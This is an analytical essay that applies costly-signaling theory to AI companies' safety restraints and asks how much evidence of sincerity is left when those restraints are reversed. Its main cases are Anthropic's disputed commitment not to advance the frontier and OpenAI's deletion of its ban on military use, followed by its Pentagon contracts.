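# When AI companies reverse their safety restraints: what is left of the signal

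## Costly signals and safety restraints

AI companies sometimes give up money, speed or customers for what they say are safety or ethical reasons. A company may hold back a finished model, turn down a contract, or promise to stop training its next system if certain safeguards are not ready. Such refusals, and promises to refuse, are safety restraints. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to forbid military use of its models. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Many observers came to count these restraints as evidence of good motives, but all three companies later dropped or weakened them.

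Whether those observers reasoned well depends on how a restraint can be evidence of a motive. Outsiders do not sit in on board meetings, and they cannot check whether a company would have made the same decision without publicity. They want to know whether the company is sincere, meaning that it would give up substantial profit or speed for safety even if nobody rewarded it, or opportunistic, meaning that it would not. ("Sincere" is shorthand for how a company's leaders would decide, and new leaders may decide differently.) Both types have reason to publish reassuring statements and hire some safety researchers. Their behavior should diverge only when restraint requires a large sacrifice, so observers look at what a company gives up. A costly signal is an act that gives observers information about a hidden trait because those who lack the trait would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires.

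### Spence's job market

The standard version of the idea comes from a labor economics paper, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they will be. In its example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive group is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs the more productive group half as much. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the employer believes that people above some level of education are the productive ones, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

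Suppose the employer sets the bar at 1.5 units. A less productive applicant who studies that much earns 2, pays 1.5 and keeps 0.5, less than the wage of 1 available without studying. A more productive applicant pays only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, more than the wage of 1. So only the more productive applicants study, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. With the bar at 0.8, the less productive applicants would keep 1.2 and study too. With the bar at 2.5, even the more productive applicants would keep only 0.75, so nobody would study. The two groups separate only if the bar lies between 1 and 2. In general, a signal separates two types only if it costs one type more than that type gains from it, and costs the other type less.

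Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone pays for the signal but nobody learns anything from it. If half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without, everyone studies because the extra 0.5 in pay exceeds the cost of studying. The employer then can't use the diploma to tell the two groups apart.

For an AI company, the restraint takes the place of education, and the higher wage becomes the benefits of a reputation for safety, such as easier recruitment, friendlier regulators and cautious corporate customers. The analogy is imperfect because productive applicants find studying easier, whereas three months of lost sales are the same loss for any company. The two types of company must therefore differ in what they gain. A sincere company values the reduced risk of harm from the delay, while an opportunistic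 company gains only the reputation. A restraint therefore separates them when the lost revenue exceeds what the reputation is worth, so turning down a contract too small to matter doesn't separate them.

The other difference is that AI companies deal with the same officials, employees and customers year after year, whereas Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. Repeated dealings give an opportunistic company a reason to behave well for a while, particularly in years when doing so requires little sacrifice.

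### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff; Wolitzky (2024) gives the formal version in *Lecture 4*. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that must assign a new employee, Sally, to a hard or an easy job without knowing her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the hard one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can just ask her. If the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her answer, since she would say the same thing either way. If she is tempted to exaggerate only a little, her answer can still give the firm a rough idea of her ability.

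Sincere and opportunistic AI companies both want the public to believe them when they say "We take safety seriously." Every company wants its audience to reach the same conclusion about its motives, and Wolitzky notes that no equilibrium of the game is informative under that condition. This doesn't apply to everything an AI company says. When it warns a competitor about a security flaw in software that both of them use, it has little to gain by lying.

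### Costs already paid and costs promised

Most restraints involve more than a bare statement but less than a large loss, and the timing of the loss matters. International relations scholars worked this out by studying how governments make threats and promises believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically by committing themselves in front of a domestic public that will punish them for backing down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

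When an AI company delays a release or refuses a contract, the revenue it loses becomes a sunk cost once the delay has happened or the customer has gone elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company instead gave selected partners access for defensive work. Anthropic could not later recover whatever revenue a general release would have earned in the following weeks.

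Pledges about weapons and promises to pause tie hands instead. So did the voluntary commitments on pre-release product safety, security and public trust that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Signing required almost nothing of the companies at the time, but later they faced either the work of complying or embarrassment if somebody checked, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did.

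A promise ties its maker's hands only if the maker would lose more than it gained by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this point about states that might acquire very powerful AI. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its promise, because the gains would far outweigh any damage to its reputation. The same reasoning applies to a company that promised to stay out of a market when the market was small and the promise cost little. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but real leaders sometimes do, and he treated this as a puzzle his theory had not solved.

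Many AI restraints fit neither of Fearon's categories well. A standing ban on military customers costs a company little on the day it announces the ban, but the company loses revenue every year the ban lasts, even without a breach. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) calls these installment costs and adds a fourth type, reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover by following through.

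| Type of cost | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Up front, whatever it does next | Sales lost during a delay that is now over |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to pause training |
| Installment | Later, for as long as the restraint lasts | Revenue forgone each year under a ban on military use |
| Reducible | Up front, with a return if it follows through | Research on interpretable models that makes promised safeguards cheaper |

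Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in an allied country. He distinguished installments that the sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying. If the sender can stop, observers have to guess whether it will keep paying, and the signal may need tied hands to support it. A reversible restraint, which the company can withdraw by its own decision, is usually of this second kind.

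OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows the difficulty. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it and argued that what counts is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

The cost of keeping a safety restraint can also rise after a company adopts it. On June 5, 2026, a US national security directive required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit government use of their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A company that had adopted such limits when they cost it a few sales now stood to lose its federal business.

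To test how people respond to these types of cost, Quek asked 1,707 American adults in December 2017 whether a fictional country would carry out a threat, with the cost of the signal set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at the high level, while reducible costs helped even at the low level. The scenario was a territorial dispute between unnamed countries, so the result applies only loosely to AI companies, and the study measured what people believed rather than whether they were right. Still, it suggests that audiences give little credit for small sacrifices, which is roughly how they should respond under Spence's model.

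### The likelihood ratio

In Spence's tidy case the employer ends up certain who is who. A real restraint shifts an observer's opinion by some amount, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability that a sincere company would perform the act, divided by the probability that an opportunistic company would. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds of sincerity before × likelihood ratio

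Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that a company is sincere, or odds of 1 to 3. The company then delays a finished model by six months for more safety testing. The observer estimates that a sincere company in that position would do this with probability 60%, and an opportunistic one with probability 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 3, or a 50% chance that the company is sincere.

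The result depends heavily on the 20% chance that an opportunistic company would also have waited. That chance could be higher if the model was unreliable or the company lacked the computing power to serve it to customers. At 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the observer's estimate rises only from 25% to about 29%. Both kinds of company are about equally likely to adopt a slogan about safety, so its ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should barely change.

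Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, and there are probably too few companies and comparable decisions to do so. Two people who agree on every fact about a delay can still disagree about the ratio. The calculation is useful mainly because they have to say what they think an opportunistic company would have done. If a company later withdraws or weakens a restraint, that reversal is further evidence and requires a second step in the calculation.

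### Signaling by AI companies

The restraints hardest to score this way are often in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a framework might require the company to add specified security measures and misuse filters before releasing a model if tests show it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic applied safeguards of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Some frameworks also contain a promise to pause, or a clause letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.

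Publishing a safety framework is easier than obeying one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the properties of a signal, meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for. Outsiders can read a framework, but they see much less of the testing and internal decisions under it. Publication itself also earns a company credit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their frameworks as one of six domains. If every leading developer publishes a framework because investors and officials expect it, publication becomes less useful for telling developers apart. Outsiders would then learn more from what each framework obliges a company to give up, and from whether the company gives it up when required.

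*Decoding Intentions* was an early attempt to apply signaling theory to AI companies. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it in October 2023 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote for policymakers who need to judge intentions in AI. Two of their three case studies covered military AI and governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and the third covered private companies and large language models. *Decoding Intentions* adopted the four types of cost in the table above, but it defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

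The company case study compared two acts, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the risks its testers had found. The authors thought this worked poorly as a signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and pushed competitors to hurry. Google, for example, had set up a fast track for product reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. The authors considered this an installment cost, since Anthropic had accepted the possible loss of future revenue, and thought it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. But by the time they wrote, the delay was over and its cost was sunk, so the lost revenue was weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back again.

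The comparison was unwelcome at OpenAI, where Toner was then on the board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put the company at risk during a federal investigation.

When *Decoding Intentions* appeared, OpenAI's ban on military use, Google's pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause were all still in force. The companies' later reversals raise three questions to examine through the cases. First, how much should a reversal, or the prospect of one, lower an observer's confidence in a company's sincerity (the discount)? Second, can a reversible restraint signal anything if an opportunistic company can adopt it while it is easy to keep and drop it once it becomes burdensome? Third, how does justified updating differ from abandonment? A reversal is justified updating if a sincere company would also have made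 it given what had changed. It is abandonment if the restraint had become burdensome and no new reason bearing on its purpose had appeared.

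## Anthropic's reported restraint on advancing the frontier

In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot but did not release it publicly until a competitor had released one. Around the same time, several people who spoke with the company's leaders or staff came away believing that Anthropic would not "push the frontier", meaning roughly that it would not release models more capable than any its competitors offered. By 2026 it was releasing such models. This was a reversal only if Anthropic had promised not to, and people who took part in those conversations still disagree about whether it had.

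### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it had since begun deploying Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems was smaller.

The reasons come mostly from chief executive Dario Amodei. Perrigo interviewed him and nine senior employees for TIME in *Inside Anthropic* (2024). In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 staff. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company famous and rich, but he worried that it might set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He decided to wait. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and a race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected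 he had made the right choice, though it was "not totally clear-cut."

Perrigo wrote that the decision had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. NDTV reported that Amodei, on a podcast in February 2026, called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it, while the world had probably gained a few months. Neither man offered a calculation, both were judging with hindsight, and Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. What we can learn about a company from a sacrifice depends on the loss its leaders expected at the time, and in the summer of 2022 no chatbot had yet shown how big the market was. The expected loss was probably well below the billions people now cite, though it could still have been large for a startup of 50 people.

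An opportunistic company might also have had reasons to wait. Anthropic's earliest investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Perrigo links them to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. A startup that depended on such people had something to gain from looking cautious. However, Anthropic seems not to have publicized the delay until March 2023, and a company that waited to improve its reputation would normally want people to know sooner.

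Anthropic did eventually get credit for its restraint. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community thought Amodei's warnings more credible than those of OpenAI's Sam Altman because Anthropic had withheld Claude. *Decoding Intentions* drew much the same conclusion about the company.

### Documents and recollections

Critics often quote a line from Anthropic's 2023 essay: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." In context, the company was explaining why it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It added that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and gave its decision to withhold Claude as an example. The passage does not rule out releasing a leading model later.

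Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models for its safety research because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It said it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working on outdated systems. It also said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to build more capable models only if it could meet safety standards. So Anthropic was already distinguishing commitments from its general approach, and it did not list staying behind the frontier as a commitment.

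On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Amodei said he thought Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or try to build models far bigger than those of other organizations. But a leaked investor presentation predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

People's recollections of private conversations go further than any of these documents:

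- Moskovitz came away from talking to Amodei with the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch."
- The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.
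- Ruben Bloom, who has worked on the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier." They offered this as a reason to worry less about their working there.
- Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had perceived a promise not to push capabilities forward and had confronted many employees about what he saw as its violation. He conceded that the evidence for the promise is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside.

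The statements by Bloom and Habryka appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had the same impression. When the dispute began in 2024, he remembered hearing the claim many times but could not find a specific source for it.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, denies that there was a promise. He talked regularly with senior staff before joining the company and never heard one of them make it. He could remember the idea coming up only once before 2024, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. By his account, staff said they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, and he attributed the belief in a promise to honest miscommunication and to distortion as people repeated what they had heard. Other employees have described staying behind the frontier as the company's working priority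 at the time, not as a commitment.

Much of what circulated among people who know each other and use the same forums could have been distorted in retelling. That doesn't explain the accounts from Moskovitz and Gwern, who both described talking to Amodei himself. Their accounts are not fully independent, though, because Gwern wrote the account down more than a year later, after Moskovitz's had become known. The investor presentation doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can train the best models and still decline to release them first. Amodei probably described something like Gwern's version in 2022, but the public evidence can't show whether he presented it as a plan or a promise.

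### From second place to first

The release of Claude in March 2023 is consistent with every version of the reported restraint. Amodei had waited because he didn't want to start a race, but by then ChatGPT had already started one. Claude 2, released that July, is also consistent because it was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, though it could take in much longer documents.

The argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic announced that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks. Perrigo described it as, by some measures, the most capable publicly available system. The size of the advance was less clear than the marketing suggested, because Anthropic mainly compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than Claude 3 on the tests where both had scores, and Anthropic partly acknowledged this in a footnote to the announcement. Even so,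 some users found Claude 3 better at programming.

Anthropic's stated reasoning had also shifted. A year earlier, the company had justified building frontier models mainly as a way to study them. In the announcement, it hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes. Amodei told Perrigo that how dangerous AI will be is an empirical question, and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. But Anthropic had studied the first Claude for months without selling it. The expense had changed since then. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in the generation after that. A company that needs that much money has to earn or raise it, and both are harder with the second-best product.

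By then Anthropic also had a written safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which made releases depend on a model's dangers and safeguards instead of on what competitors had released. Hubinger said the company had made its intentions clear there. Many readers had not understood it as replacing an older policy, because Anthropic had never publicly acknowledged one. In *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who considered Anthropic the best frontier company on safety, asked it to confirm that the framework had replaced the rule against meaningfully advancing the frontier, or else to clarify. Another forum user asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art.

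In April 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, were "very clearly the frontier." That month Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, not because it was ahead of its competitors. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the company said it was now confident in new guardrails, and that the release came just over a week after it had confidentially filed to go public. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic dropped a policy that had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. That limit could not have worked as a signal while it was secret, whatever its purpose.

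### Whether Anthropic reversed anything

If Anthropic never committed to restraint, Claude 3 reversed nothing, and the 2022 delay is as good evidence as it ever was. It may still be weaker evidence than the company's admirers assumed. Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang", a short period in which Anthropic had a more powerful model than the public had seen. His decision shows how he weighed a possible race against possible revenue when the company was tiny and no race had started. It is much weaker evidence of what he would do with thousands of times more money at stake and several competitors close behind. On this reading, people who expected Anthropic to keep holding back were relying on their own extrapolation.

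Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic may not strictly have promised anything. But he argues that it should at least have known that many people believed it had, and that some of them were making major life decisions on that basis. He saw no sign that anyone at the company had tried to correct this belief.

The evidence for this charge is much stronger for the period after March 2024 than for the period before. For the charge to hold before then, Anthropic's leaders would have had to know what listeners were inferring from private conversations, and Hubinger's account suggests that at least some insiders did not know. After Claude 3 was released, people argued about the supposed promise on public forums, and Anthropic employees joined in. Mowshowitz overstates the company's silence, because it did answer at least one outsider who asked. But that answer reached the public through a forum comment,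 which few of the people who had relied on the impression would have seen.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, gave one reason for this silence in his reply to *Asks for Anthropic*. He said that staff who write in public have to protect confidential information, so he routinely checks even forum comments with several colleagues, and that readers treat a misremembered detail as a lie. That explains why individual employees keep quiet, but it is a poor excuse for a company that could have settled the matter with two sentences on its website. In the same discussion, another participant accused Anthropic of "silent reneging" on its commitment.

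Even if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic still delayed the release and lost sales. But an opportunistic company would be more likely to leave a useful misunderstanding in place, so Anthropic's doing so would be evidence of opportunism. The delay may also have been more worthwhile for Anthropic than it looked, if Amodei could foresee that it would win over recruits and investors who expected more restraint to follow.

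An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. The observer from the previous section starts out 25% confident that the company is sincere. If a sincere company would have delayed Claude with probability 60% and an opportunistic one with probability 15%, the delay has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the observer's confidence to 57%. If an opportunistic company would also have been twice as likely as a sincere one to leave the misunderstanding uncorrected, confidence falls to 40%. If the prospect of winning over supporters also doubles the chance that an opportunistic company would have delayed, from 15% to 30%, confidence returns to 25%. The last step assumes that Amodei foresaw this benefit in the summer of 2022, and there is little evidence that he did. So for an observer who accepts Mowshowitz's charge at all, 40% is closer to a fair estimate than 25%.

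The charge also bears on honesty, which is separate from sincerity as defined here. A company could be willing to give up large profits for safety and still let its supporters believe something false, perhaps because it thought their help would make AI safer. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic in 2022 needed to know about both traits, but the delay was evidence only of sincerity.

An implied restraint is hard to hold a company to, so it does little to constrain one. Moskovitz, Gwern and Bloom each heard their assurances in private and remembered different wordings, so the public could not agree on what would count as a breach. Claude 3 probably broke a restraint on any advance at all, but whether it broke a restraint on only meaningful advances depends on which version of GPT-4 one compares it with and how much weight one gives to programming. Anthropic could benefit from the assurance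 as long as people believed it, without ever having to announce that it had ended.

Habryka says that when he raised the matter with Anthropic employees, they also distinguished the vague things people had said about capabilities from the Responsible Scaling Policy. They told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Anthropic removed the central promise from that policy in 2026.

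## OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's published usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others, and its example was "develop or use weapons." OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing the change.

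### The edit

Journalists noticed the change within days. After The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported it, OpenAI said it had rewritten the whole page to make it "clearer" and "more readable." Spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal, easy-to-remember principles, such as "Don't harm others," but declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the update was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions."

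OpenAI gave a fuller version of this defense to The Washington Times (2024), saying it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use covered beneficial projects like its work with DARPA to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The ban was ambiguous, and that may have been awkward for OpenAI, because its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) links the collaboration to a program that DARPA announced in 2023, when the ban was still in force.

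OpenAI could have fixed the problem by adding an exemption for defensive cybersecurity, but it deleted the whole phrase. Afterwards, its spokesperson would not say what the rule meant for armies. It was now unclear whether most military work was allowed, when previously only a few projects had been in doubt.

A company that edits a public promise never has to break it, since its conduct complies with the old rule before the edit and with the new rule afterwards. Because OpenAI didn't announce the change, outsiders could object only if they compared the two versions, and even that may not have been enough. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarized the same rewrite for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The summary covers new rules on profanity in chatbot names and on chatbots for romantic companionship, but doesn't mention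 the deleted military ban.

OpenAI changed the rule without announcing it and gave its reasons only after a journalist asked. Its first answer left out the national security work. The staff rewriting a long page may not have thought this line deserved an announcement. But a company has more reason to publicize a change it can defend on safety grounds than one it expects to be criticized for, so the silence counts against OpenAI. It counts only modestly, because anyone could read the page and reporters caught the change in less than a week.

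### What the ban cost OpenAI

The ban was a rule for customers. OpenAI told them it might require changes to a product that broke its policies, and might suspend accounts for serious violations. Many readers took this as a promise that OpenAI itself would turn down military business, but the company was reluctant to confirm it. In March 2023 an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and satellite analysis to the US military, publicly discussed using something like ChatGPT to help its analysts. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when reporters asked OpenAI how it would enforce the ban in that case, a spokesperson sent them a link to the policy and declined to comment further. If OpenAI had already decided to refuse the agency, it could have said so and received credit for it.

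The military could also get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which the ban did not cover. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reports that Microsoft began offering GPT-4 to the agencies in June 2023, and that an official confirmed a Defense Department research office would experiment with it. That October, Microsoft suggested to the Pentagon that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, could produce pictures for training battle management software. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reports that Microsoft said its own usage policies, not OpenAI's, would govern anything the Pentagon bought through Microsoft. OpenAI said it was not involved in the pitch, and Microsoft said it had not begun such work.

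The direct business OpenAI gave up is harder to estimate. GZERO Media cites a Brookings Institution analysis in which yearly US military spending on AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. That total is a poor measure of OpenAI's lost sales, because it covers AI of every kind and ChatGPT did not exist until three months into that year. In November 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. OpenAI said in April 2024, three months after the edit, that it had still sold nothing to the Defense Department. This suggests that OpenAI lost little revenue in 2023, though there may have been willing buyers that year, since military sales take a long time to arrange.

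In Quek's terms, the ban was an installment cost that OpenAI could stop bearing. The cost was small, and even an opportunistic company would have been happy to have such a rule in 2023, when it pleased employees and the public and turned away few customers. Suppose a sincere company would have had the ban with probability 80% and an opportunistic one with probability 60%. An observer who was initially 25% confident in OpenAI's sincerity should then have become only about 31% confident. On those numbers, the ban had added little confidence for the later reversal to remove. Anyone who lost a great deal of faith in OpenAI in January 2024 had probably read too much into the ban.

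### From cybersecurity to classified networks

At first OpenAI described its military work as peaceful. At Davos in January 2024, Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, talked about cybersecurity and preventing suicide among veterans. That August, Microsoft and the data company Palantir partnered to offer GPT-4 and other tools to US defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings, as Fortune (2024) reported. In October OpenAI published a statement embracing national security work.

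On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data so that US forces could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Although the project was for defense against unmanned aircraft, the joint statement also listed "legacy manned platforms," meaning aircraft with people in them, among the threats to US forces, according to The Independent's *OpenAI announces weapons company partnership to provide AI tech to military*. Citing internal messages seen by the Washington Post, The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees asked how the company would prevent the technology from being used against such aircraft. Others supported the deal, and management defended it.

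The first large direct contract, in June 2025, was for one year and up to $200 million, and OpenAI said officials planned to use its models for tasks such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The official scope was wider, covering prototypes for both administration and "warfighting," according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also lists a two-year award with the same ceiling in July 2025. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a single July deal for OpenAI alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and xAI, so adding the two figures would be unwise.

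On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million military and civilian users. The Pentagon wanted the model to be available for "all lawful uses." *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed after months of considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. OpenAI kept its standard guardrails on the model, whereas Google and xAI had removed some of theirs. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved the tool for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing.

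By then OpenAI had also agreed to supply models for classified networks, in a deal reached on February 27, just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Before the deal, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, but still wanted an agreement, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The day after the deal, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), titled with the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out three red lines. These barred using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

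The contract language OpenAI published is looser than these red lines. It lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes." It forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI relied on other protections to close the gap. It would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and would keep control of its safety filters. Its engineers and safety researchers would stay involved, and it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also said the contract locked in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time. The published excerpt gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the other applicable directives it mentions.

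Critics focused on surveillance. Software can now combine scattered records of people's movements, finances and searches into detailed profiles, and legal experts told Fortune (2026) that existing law might not clearly prohibit doing this to Americans on a large scale. On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment that barred intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance using commercially bought data. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported a day later that nobody had formally signed the new language.

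Public pressure had therefore led OpenAI to tighten the agreement's limits within days. Yet OpenAI had said the first version had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified use, which suggests that outsiders should be careful about relying on its descriptions of its own contracts. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had released only snippets of the contract, so nobody outside could check whether other clauses weakened the limits.

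The same problem came up again in September, through contract papers that the Pentagon released in a lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a clause in them sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI and the Pentagon both said the document was a draft. OpenAI added that it had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received were labeled as drafts. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, saying the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and would hurt the company if it were false. If it is true, OpenAI kept a restraint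 that the public would never have heard about without the lawsuit.

### Clarification or withdrawal

In January 2024 OpenAI said its revised policy still banned using its tools to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance or destroy property. If the revision was only a clarification, later military work should have stayed within those limits.

For most of 2024, OpenAI's statements about its own work were consistent with this. The Anduril partnership is a borderline case. A system that helps shoot down a drone destroys property and arguably amounts to using a weapon, though many people who dislike military AI would accept it as a way to protect soldiers. The 2026 agreement is a clear departure, because "all lawful purposes" includes operations meant to kill people, as long as humans keep whatever control the rules require. The agreement also goes further than Lucy Suchman,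 a scholar of technology and war, suggested in January 2024, when she told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided developing weapons, narrowly defined.

The record fits a step-by-step withdrawal of the ban much better than a narrow clarification of it. OpenAI need not have planned the later contracts in January 2024. Its leaders may have meant what they said then and changed their minds as the models improved and the Pentagon's interest grew. OpenAI says it held off on classified work until its safeguards were ready, which would itself be a restraint. But once the blanket ban was gone, each new contract went only a little further than the previous one, and the company never had to defend the whole change from banning "military and warfare" uses to working on classified networks.

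In 2026, OpenAI eventually argued that the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting the technology too. People can disagree with that, but it is a substantive reason to do military work, and OpenAI could have given it in January 2024, when it was talking about readability.

### Other companies

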